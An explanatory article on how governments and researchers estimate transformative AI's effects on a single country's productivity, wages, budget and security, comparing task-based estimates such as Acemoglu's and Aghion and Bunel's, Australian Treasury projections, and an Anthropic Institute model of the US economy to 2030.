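# How the economic and national-security effects of transformative AI on a single country have been assessed

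## What such an assessment estimates, and who makes them

Since 2024, governments, budget offices, research institutes and AI companies have tried to estimate how very capable artificial intelligence would affect a single country. They ask how much it would add to output, how many people would lose or change jobs, how tax revenue and public debt would change, and whether the country would become more or less secure and independent. Most of this work concerns the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Europe. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritize such research. They expected a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

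Many countries, including Australia, will have to plan for AI that they neither build nor own. In remarks that the Australian Treasury (2026) published on 1 September, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said that AI was shaping up to be the biggest economic transformation of a lifetime and that the leaps behind it were happening in "frontier labs and start-ups". The strongest of those labs are American and Chinese. One of the American companies, Anthropic, plans a A$32 billion data centre in Queensland. Australia may therefore host data centres and retrain workers while owning little of the AI business. Its Treasury still has to project the economy and the budget forty years ahead, and its *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), which runs to 2065–66, opens with a chapter on AI.

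### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change an economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This definition doesn't specify what the AI can do, so economists who study it usually assume a set of capabilities. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They meant millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

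Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a level of capability. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses a working definition of AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A country could have access to AGI for years and change slowly because its firms were slow to use it. A country could also change greatly without AGI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary of a Canadian government workshop, argues that even if AI had stopped improving in 2026, it would probably still bring unprecedented change as it gradually spread through the economy, much as electricity took time to reach new processes and business models.

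Definitions of AGI also differ, and Negele and colleagues compare several. OpenAI's requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes manual labour. The International AI Safety Report's describes a system that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks, which seem to include only office work.

Whether AGI includes physical work can change the whole assessment. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US labour market with two groups of workers. One group holds cognitive jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, and the other does everything else, such as wiring houses or putting up buildings. AI directly affects only the cognitive group, and the people it displaces look for work mainly in the other one. A government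 that reads this analysis will want to know how long a software engineer takes to become an electrician. If AGI includes physical work, robots can wire houses too, so displaced workers can no longer rely on finding jobs in the second group, and the government has to ask how people who can't sell their labour will get an income. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030.

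Loose use of the term has already caused a public dispute. In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, observed that Australia's communications minister had declared AGI "already here" about a week before the Treasury projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, the same rate as a decade earlier. Browne is right that such a rate does not describe transformative AI. But slow adoption could produce the same figure even with very capable machines, so official figures of this kind, if correct, would not support his further inference that AI will have fallen far short of human intelligence.

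### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced within a country's borders in a year, whoever owns the producers. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Small differences in its growth rate compound. An economy growing at 2 percent a year is 2.2 times as large after forty years, while one growing at 3 percent is 3.3 times as large.

GDP misses some of what AI does. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz on free digital goods and on quality improvements in personalised services, neither of which the statistics capture well. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Coyle also complains that almost all economic studies of AI look at its potential to raise productivity, and few address what the higher productivity will be for. This matters for projections because if AI makes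 legal memos nearly free and clients want only a few more of them, output rises by much less than the saving in lawyers' time would suggest.

Output can grow because people work more hours or because firms install more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the part that more workers or machines do not explain. Economists obtain it by subtraction:

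TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in labour) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. Korinek and colleagues put it at about 60 percent in the United States. The rest goes to owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and the stock of capital by 3 percent. Labour accounts for 0.6 points of the growth and capital for 1.2, which leaves TFP growth of 0.7 percent. Labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 1.5 percent, more than TFP, because each worker also had more equipment.

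AI can raise GDP in more than one way. A new data centre is capital, so a building boom can raise GDP without raising TFP. Software that lets the same staff finish more work with the same equipment raises TFP. Estimates of AI's effect on TFP are therefore not directly comparable with estimates of its effect on GDP or labour productivity, though public debate often treats them as interchangeable.

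The labour share also matters for its own sake. In a country with a national income of 100, workers might receive 60. If AI raises income to 120 but the labour share falls to 48 percent, workers receive 57.6, which leaves them slightly poorer as a group even though the country is a fifth richer.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A national assessment also has to consider other models. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the British government's science advisers wrote for policymakers, focuses on the most capable systems when it discusses capability, but its discussion of adoption also covers slightly weaker general models, which firms deploy widely, and narrow specialised ones.

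Cass-Beggs and da Mota define national security as the security and defence of a state, including its citizens, economy and institutions, and they count crime, energy, food and cybersecurity along with military threats. Nobody can add these up into a single figure like GDP, so assessments of security mostly describe situations a country might face.

### Forecasts, conditional projections and scenarios

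A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is. Negele and colleagues cite one from a theoretical study, a 40 percent chance that automating AI research could compress three years of progress into four months. With enough forecasts of this kind, anyone can check whether the events a forecaster gave a 40 percent chance happened about 40 percent of the time.

A conditional projection estimates what would happen if certain inputs held. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity. They got very different results because they used different inputs, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Both calculations can be correct, so the remaining disagreement is about which inputs are realistic.

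A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Its writers use it to test plans and do not assign it a probability. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios and left the question of how likely they were out of scope. *Foresight on AI* (2026), by the Canadian government's foresight body, Policy Horizons Canada, also warns that its scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A scenario fails if its parts contradict one another or if it gives planners nothing they had not already thought of, but not simply because it never happens.

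Published work mixes scenarios, conditional projections and forecasts. Korinek and colleagues call their cases scenarios and attach no odds to them, but each contains a conditional projection that derives growth and unemployment rates from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. Quoting the growth rate of the most extreme case without its assumptions turns it into a forecast that Korinek and colleagues did not make. Scenario work also includes unlabelled judgements of likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a halt in AI progress unlikely, and the foreword to the British scenarios calls it clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030. Without numbers, these forecasts are harder to check than a stated percentage.

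Every conditional projection also needs a baseline, the path the country would follow without AI. Korinek and colleagues compare each of their cases with an imagined United States without AI. Official projections often lack such a baseline. In its February outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, expects potential GDP, the output the economy can sustain, to grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. But Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, point out that the outlook already allows for a small gain from AI. Similarly, an Australian Treasury paper quoted by the finance site Switzer attributes some of the country's assumed 1.2 percent productivity growth to AI. Anyone who added an outside estimate of AI's effect to either country's official figure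 would count part of that effect twice.

### Why one country's result differs from the world's

The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to global growth in the medium term, according to Export Finance Australia's *World—Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity*. The effect on a given country's growth may differ greatly from this global figure.

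AI's economic effects differ between countries partly because their industries differ. *What AI windfall?* in The Financial Express reports research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that AI could raise productivity in Britain about as much as in the United States, but only half as much in Italy and Japan. Firms in Italy and Japan adopt AI less, and the sectors that stand to benefit are smaller.

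Ownership also affects a national estimate. When an Australian firm pays an American developer for a model, part of the value created in Australia becomes American income. Such payments cancel out in a global estimate, since one country's expense is another's receipt, but a national estimate must account for them. Some assessments therefore also look at gross national income, which counts what a country's residents earn at home or abroad.

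The gains also depend on access to chips and models. Negele and colleagues, who put Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 percent, imagine a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers" in which the makers decide who may use their systems and on what terms. A projection based on today's terms of access therefore includes a political assumption, usually an unstated one.

Rivals and allies matter because power is relative. A country that grows by 3 percent a year doubles its output in about 23 years, while a rival growing by 10 percent needs about seven. The slower country would be richer than before but weaker relative to that rival. An ally with frontier models might make up some of the difference by sharing them.

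### The main assessments

The authors' jobs shape what they estimate. Budget offices need estimates of revenue and debt, usually over a fixed period, and security officials need to know which dangers they have overlooked. American economists outside government also study the budget. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) examines the deficit, and *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines the federal debt. Some authors have a stake in the subject. The Anthropic Institute belongs to a company that sells frontier models, and Cass-Beggs directs an initiative to advance international governance of AI. Such a stake is a reason to look closely at which futures the authors chose to describe, though it is not evidence of error.

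| Date | Country | Author | Method | Horizon | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024, February 2026 | United States | CBO | Review of AI's possible effects, then an allowance for AI in the regular projection | 2036 | GDP, TFP, federal revenue, spending and debt |
| March 2025 (workshop), 2026 (report) | Canada | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation; workshop held with the Privy Council Office | One-day workshop with about 30 participants, five scenarios | 2030 | Risks to national and global security |
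| December 2025 | Europe | Negele and colleagues, for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations | Review of about 300 sources | 2040 | Timing of AGI, shifts in power, Europe's preparedness |
| June 2026 | United Kingdom | Government Office for Science | Five scenarios built from six uncertainties | 2030 | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, global cooperation |
| July 2026 | United States | Harris and colleagues | Conditional projection from a productivity shock | 2036 | Federal deficit |
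| July 2026 | United States | Dynan and colleagues | Scenarios combining productivity, inequality, job loss and capital's share | Long term | Federal debt and possible policy responses |
| September 2026 | Australia | Australian Treasury | Long-run economic and budget projection | 2065–66 | GDP, income per person, productivity, budget balance |
| September 2026 | United States | Korinek and colleagues, for the Anthropic Institute | Task-based economic model with three scenarios, plus a public survey | 2030 | GDP, wages, labour share, job changes, unemployment |

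## Productivity gains estimated from savings on individual tasks

Most official estimates of AI's effect on productivity start from single tasks, such as drafting a letter or answering a customer's question. Economists estimate how much cheaper AI makes these tasks and then add up the savings across the economy. They can do this because of Hulten's theorem, which the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

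### Hulten's theorem

The theorem applies to small savings. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, national productivity rises by the saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its GDP on bookkeeping, and software makes bookkeeping 10 percent cheaper. The country can keep the same books with fewer people and less equipment, saving 0.2 percent of GDP. If those people and equipment produce something else of equal value, output rises by 0.2 percent.

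Firms would also rearrange their work, perhaps by keeping more detailed books now that bookkeeping costs less. When the saving is small, the theorem holds without counting these changes. A firm that minimizes its costs has already chosen a mix of tasks from which it gains nothing by moving a dollar from one task to another, so a slight change in the mix adds almost nothing.

Nobody has cost data for every task in an economy, so economists work with averages. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI, and his calculation comes down to four inputs:

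TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour share

Exposed tasks are those that AI could affect. Only some of them are worth handing over, because the AI may cost more than the time it saves is worth. The calculation includes the labour share because the available experiments measure savings in workers' time, and a firm that saves a quarter of its staff's time on a task doesn't save on other costs, such as office space.

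### Two results from one formula

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first circulated his estimate in 2024. He put exposed tasks at 20 percent of GDP and assumed that 23 percent of them would be worth automating. The second figure came from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who found that American firms would profit from AI in only that share of computer-vision tasks at current costs. He set the saving on those tasks at 27 percent, the average of the results from a study of analysts (40 percent) and a study of customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant (14 percent). He used an exposure-adjusted labour share of 53.5 percent.

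0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 2024 version gave 0.71 percent, which the formula yields with a labour share of 57 percent. The economist Tyler Cowen warned readers in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) not to mistake the ten-year total for an annual rate. Cowen would have found 0.71 points a year plausible. Acemoglu thought even 0.71 percent over ten years might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily, and he lowered his prediction to less than 0.55 percent.

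In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept Acemoglu's formula but took new inputs from the literature. They estimated a productivity gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center compares the two sets of inputs. In the table below, the last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the replacement |
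| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the formula multiplies them, and together they produce a tenfold gap.

Exposure makes the largest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's evidence is weakest on it. Two studies that rated tasks one by one found 18.5 and 19.9 percent exposed. Aghion and Bunel chose a third study, by economists at the International Monetary Fund, which rated the abilities that jobs require and found about 60 percent exposed in the United States. The formula requires a share of GDP, which that study doesn't give. Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares are similar, which holds only if exposed tasks are not concentrated in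 a few sectors.

Acemoglu's critics have the better argument on the share of tasks worth automating. His figure of 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues and reflects costs at the time of their study, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected the share under several rates of cost decline. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate roughly half the tasks would become worth automating within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent. All these figures are based on computer vision, because nobody had done the same work for language models.

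The disagreement over cost savings is about which experiments to count. Aghion and Bunel add a study in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrowly defined. They also use a later result for the customer-service staff, whose gain had risen to about 25 percent after a few months. Gains in output overstate savings in cost, because a worker who gets 25 percent more done per hour saves only 20 percent of the time on each case. The difference is minor here but grows with the gain. A worker who becomes ten times as productive gets 900 percent more done per hour but saves only 90 percent of the time.

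Combining Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives 2.3 percent over ten years, about a third of Aghion and Bunel's result. They report a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, based on the lowest and highest values they found for each input. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but they calculated it from one chosen value per input, not from a distribution of results.

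They also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies, without using data on tasks. If AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it would add 0.8. These figures show what earlier technologies achieved once firms had learned to use them, but the method assumes that AI resembles those technologies, which an estimate should test.

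Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also start from savings on individual tasks, then account for likely adoption rates and differences between industries. Their main estimates in *Miracle or Myth?* are that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which is between Acemoglu's figure and Aghion and Bunel's, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimates a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the G7 countries with high exposure to AI.

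### Levels and growth rates in Australia's official figures

In a task-based estimate, AI lowers the cost of a set of tasks, output rises to a new level, and the extra growth then stops. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) shows this path for the United States. It projects that GDP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI, and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Once adoption is complete, growth returns to its trend, apart from a lasting increase of 0.04 percentage points caused by shifts between sectors.

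When the Australian Treasury's paper on AI came out in September 2026, reporters confused levels with rates, and AI's effect with total growth. An Australian Associated Press story in Michael West Media, *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026), described gains from AI of 1.2 percent a year by 2030. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that AI could raise productivity by 1.5 to 2 percent a year. The passages quoted in Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* support neither reading. In those passages, 1.2 percent is the assumed long-run growth rate of all labour productivity, and only part of that growth comes from AI. The 1.5 to 2 percent range is also total productivity growth, in a scenario where AI advances quickly and spreads to Australia. In the paper's downside scenario, total growth stays at its current underlying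 rate of 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

The 1.2 percent figure was based on a historical average, not on a calculation about AI. In a March submission to a parliamentary committee, Treasury (2026) said it had lowered its assumption from 1.5 to 1.2 percent in 2022, when 1.2 percent was about the average of the previous twenty years. Other governments also draw on past averages, and their assumptions range from 0.8 percent in Canada to 1.5 percent in the United Kingdom. Press reports probably mentioned 2030 because Treasury had delayed the date when it expected growth to reach the assumed rate. Mining Day's *Government's debt mountain will keep on rising under productivity rate, analysis shows* reports a delay of four years.

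The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026*, which uses the same 1.2 percent, projects that real GDP will grow by 2 percent a year over the next forty years, down from 3 percent over the past forty. It also projects that income per person will be 55 percent higher by 2065–66, equivalent to growth of 1.1 percent a year.

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body, estimated AI's own contribution separately. The August 2025 interim report of its *Harnessing data and digital technology* inquiry found that AI would likely add more than A$116 billion to the economy. That figure is based on likely gains of more than 2.3 percent in multifactor productivity (another name for TFP) and 4.3 percent in labour productivity over a decade, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. The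 final report of December 2025 kept both percentages, according to a passage reproduced in the blog post *Productivity* (2025).

These are changes in level. Australia's annual GDP is about A$2.7 trillion, and 4.3 percent of that is A$116 billion, so this sum is the extra output in a single year once the decade is over. It can't be the total for all ten years, because a gain that built up evenly to 4.3 percent would be worth about A$640 billion over the period. Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to Australian economy* (2026) covers a different study, by the consultancy EY, which also arrived at A$116 billion but with a productivity gain of up to 2.4 percent.

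Labour productivity rises more than TFP because firms buy more equipment when investment earns higher returns. In standard growth models, labour productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by the labour share. The Commission's two percentages fit that rule if the labour share is about 53.5 percent. The 4.3 percent figure therefore depends on firms making the additional investment.

The Commission drew on existing studies, whose results ranged from 0.5 to 13 percent over the decade. It chose 2.3 percent by judging which studies to believe, and relied less on Australian data than readers might infer from the precise dollar figure. The New Daily quotes a lower estimate from the Commission, A$26 billion, which is just under 1 percent of GDP. The lowest study result would give about the same percentage after the same conversion to labour productivity.

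The Commission's estimate of 4.3 percent over ten years adds about 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth, a third of the 1.2 percent the Treasury assumes. If that came on top of the current underlying rate of 0.5 to 0.8 percent, growth would reach 0.9 to 1.2 percent. Growth would match the Treasury's assumption only at the top of that range, unless something other than AI also improved.

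### Where the premises fail

How far the theorem goes wrong for large savings depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one task replaces another. Below one, the scarce task holds back the whole. Take a task that makes up 10 percent of all costs:

| | Output gain if the task gets 5% cheaper | Output gain if it gets 90% cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hulten's theorem | 0.5% | 9% |
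| Elasticity of 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 0.5% | 26% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 0.5% | 90% |

The elasticity makes almost no difference when the saving is small, but it can matter more than anything in the formula when the saving is large. Even for a 90 percent saving, the theorem remains nearly right if other tasks can't make use of the cheaper one, but it misses most of the gain if firms can redesign their products around that task.

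Large savings don't always make the estimate badly wrong. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme case for the United States, multiplying the inputs gives 14.4 percent over six years, while the MIT Stone Center lists their published result as 13.4 percent. But the formula has a ceiling that makes no sense for transformative AI. If AI could do every task in the economy at no cost, and labour's share were 57 percent, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year, because it still weights labour by its old share of the economy even when labour has become free.

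The formula also takes the list of tasks as given, so it leaves out gains from reorganising work. Aghion and Bunel's own account of electricity gives an example. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and switching its power source from water to steam or an electric motor changed little. The large gains came in the 1910s, when each machine got its own small motor and owners could rearrange the factory, which led to the assembly line. A task-based estimate made in 1900 would have counted only the saving on turning the shaft. Today's estimates similarly count the saving on answering a customer's email, but would miss the gain from reorganising a firm so that customers no longer need to write.

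The cost of a task can also keep falling after a machine takes it over. In a model by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, a firm automates a task as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. At that rate, the task costs about a quarter less after ten years and about 60 percent less after thirty. A formula that uses a single average saving counts only the savings achieved by the end of the period it covers.

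Correcting most of these premises raises the estimate, but the premise of efficient markets can make it too high. Hulten's theorem counts a freed hour as a gain because it assumes that the worker soon produces something of equal value elsewhere. With Acemoglu's inputs, AI frees about 1.2 percent of the economy's labour over ten years, which normal job turnover could absorb, but with Aghion and Bunel's it frees 12 percent. If many of those people stayed out of work, their former employers would still save money, but national output would rise by much less than the formula gives. Aghion and Bunel are concerned instead that a few large firms control the data and computing power AI depends on. They argue that similar dominance discouraged new companies and slowed growth after the computer boom.

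The most serious omission is research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu presents his paper as an account of AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the largest channels. The essay argues that even a modest change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, but they acknowledge that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and to GNoME, which proposes new materials. A faster flow of ideas would permanently raise productivity growth, whereas cheaper tasks raise productivity only once. But people still have to make and test the proposed materials, and Aghion and Bunel do not estimate the size of the effect.

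Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College Business School has tried to measure AI as an innovation, using investment in software, research and data. According to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, his central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. His US estimate is far higher than Acemoglu's, but it extends recent investment trends and so does not describe transformative AI either.

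Three of the formula's premises fail under transformative AI, because savings are large, firms invent new kinds of work and machines take part in research. The fourth, that freed workers quickly find work of equal value, becomes much less plausible as their number grows. The formula then can't give even a rough estimate of the total gain.

### The case for a ten-year estimate

Acemoglu's defence is that he was estimating the next ten years and did not expect AI to transform science in that time. History gives this some support. Electricity took about thirty years to show up in productivity because factories had to reorganise and invest first. Adoption still limits what AI can do for most countries. According to the Treasury paper that Switzer quotes, two-thirds of Australian businesses report using AI in some form, but fewer than a tenth call their use significant. The four inputs also make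 disagreements easier to locate, because anyone who thinks 0.07 points a year is far too low has to identify which input is wrong and support that with a study.

This is a good defence of the formula but a weaker one of the inputs from 2024, which came from experiments with assistants that helped with single pieces of work. In The Australian Financial Review's *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (2026), Jim Chalmers contrasts the chatbots of 2022 with current systems that solve problems in hundreds of steps, and notes that AI may come to develop itself. Newer data already give higher results within the same framework. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from records of how people use its Claude models. Those records probably overstate the gains, since people bring AI the work it does well, but they show that "present evidence" no longer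 points to 0.07.

A treasury that projects forty years ahead can't rely on the ten-year defence. At 1.2 percent a year, Australian labour productivity would rise by 61 percent over forty years. If AI contributed 0.4 percentage points of that annual growth for the first decade and nothing replaced it afterwards, the rise would be about 43 percent. The Treasury's constant rate therefore holds only if later advances, in AI or in something else, arrive about as often as they did in the twenty years before 2022.

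## A model of output, wages and unemployment: the United States to 2030

Adding up savings on individual tasks gives an estimate of productivity, but it doesn't show who will receive the gain or what will happen to the people whose tasks AI takes over. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a model of the US economy that covers both questions. Korinek and colleagues add up the same task savings using Hulten's theorem, then add a capital supply that adjusts slowly, two groups of workers, and a process by which people who lose their jobs look for new ones. The model produces monthly paths for GDP, wages, the labour share and unemployment up to January 2030.

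### The five inputs

In the model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and each contract review is an instance of that task. AI may do some instances while people still do others. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's part in the economy with five numbers, which they set at three levels for 2030.

| Input | Meaning | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
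| Tasks affected | Share of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | Share of the instances of those tasks for which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | Rise in productivity where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated | Share of AI's work that it does instead of a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks | New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

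For mid-2026, they put the share of tasks affected by AI at 14 percent, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work. They set diffusion, the share of those tasks that AI actually does, at 10 percent. This is lower than the 18 percent of firms that a Census Bureau survey found using AI in late 2025, because a firm that uses AI does so for only a few of its tasks. Multiplying the two shares means that AI did 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. By 2030 it does 4, 12 or 30 percent, depending on the scenario, which is about a threefold, ninefold or twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

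The starting values for the gain per task come from field trials and from firms at the frontier of AI use. They are lower than an estimate from Claude conversations, which implies that AI makes people about five times as productive. The share automated also has some basis in current use. People hand over the whole task in about half of the conversations on Claude's website and about three quarters of the requests through its developer interface. In the United States, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then were about half as numerous until 2017. The modest scenario continues the ratio from that later period, while the extreme one assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

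### From task savings to GDP

The paper works through the substantial scenario as an example:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per task = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The gain per task enters as a natural logarithm, so the 57 percent in the table becomes 0.45. TFP is therefore about 3 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI (the exact solution is 2.9 percent). The labour share of 60 percent is a conventional value. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the US share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but using that figure would lower the result only from 3.2 to 2.9 percent.

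In the formula, the TFP gain also depends heavily on adoption. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the …* (2026) that he expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than people think. Combining the extreme scenario's tasks and gains with the modest scenario's diffusion gives a TFP gain of 4.8 percent, much closer to the substantial scenario's result than to the extreme scenario's.

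GDP rises by more than TFP because firms add capital. When AI takes over contract reviews, a law firm pays for computing instead of lawyers' time, but most of the lawyers stay in the workforce and eventually produce something else. The economy then has nearly as many people at work as before and much more equipment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than without AI. Capital's share of income is about 0.4, so each extra percent of capital raises output by about 0.4 percent. Investment in the additional capital therefore adds about 5.5 percent to GDP, which is most of the total gain. TFP adds 3.1 percent, including a little from faster research, and higher unemployment subtracts about 0.5 percent. The sum is 8.1 percent, close to the model's exact 8.3 percent.

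Research adds very little to output by 2030. In the model, a given share of GDP goes to research, so a richer economy spends more on it, but new ideas take decades to accumulate. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Models in which AI automates research itself can produce explosive growth, and Korinek and colleagues call their own figure a likely lower bound.

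### Why slow-adjusting capital holds wages down

In the model, firms pay out all they earn to workers and to owners of capital. A productivity gain must therefore raise wages, or the rental price of capital (what a firm pays for a year's use of a machine or a building), or both:

labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in rental price ≈ TFP gain

Automation makes firms want much more capital within a few years, and they bid up its rental price. In the model, a 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent, and by 2030 the rental price is 4.6 percent higher. Multiplied by capital's share of 0.4, that increase takes up about 1.8 points of the 3-point TFP gain. The remaining 1.2 points, divided by the labour share of 0.6, raise the average wage in the worked example to about 2 percent above its level without AI. If investors supplied any amount of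 capital at the old price, workers would receive the whole gain and the average wage would be about 5.5 percent higher.

The wage can also fall. Once a machine takes over a task, its owner receives everything the worker used to earn from that task, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. When many machines each save only a little, demand for capital rises a lot but there is little gain to share. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo named this "so-so automation". Under Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula, the average wage in the substantial scenario rises only if a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by more than about 1.3 percent.

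Their figure of 3 is a judgement. It is half of a long-run estimate by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, which describes how savings respond over decades, but is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that automated cognitive work runs largely on compute, which investors finance in a world market and build in a year or two.

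Korinek had already modelled the same mechanism with Donghyun Suh. Their abstract, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describes wages as depending on "a race between automation and capital accumulation". In that model, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

### How displaced workers find new jobs

AI directly affects only the cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's tasks, three quarters of them (9 percent of all tasks) without a worker. New tasks replace a quarter of that loss, which leaves 6.75 percent. Augmentation frees a little more labour, because firms use only half of the time it saves to do more of the same task. The freed labour spreads over all the remaining work, so employment in the other occupations has to grow by nearly 8 percent.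 Cognitive employment has to fall by nearly 5 percent, a smaller percentage because the cognitive group is larger.

This takes time because employers are slow to cut pay in cognitive jobs and the people they lay off find it hard to change occupation. Each year employers close only half of the gap between the current wage and the wage at which everyone would keep a job, and they lay people off in the meantime. In normal times only one in seven Americans who find a job moves between the two groups, from which Korinek and colleagues infer that looking for work outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as looking within it. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be looking at once for jobs that don't exist yet. AI has not displaced enough people to test either of the lower figures.

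Readers can run the model with their own inputs on Anthropic's website *What will our economic future look like?* In the substantial scenario shown there, 25 of every 1,000 workers leave the cognitive occupations by 2030. Of those 25, 18 have found work in the other group by then and 7 have not yet done so.

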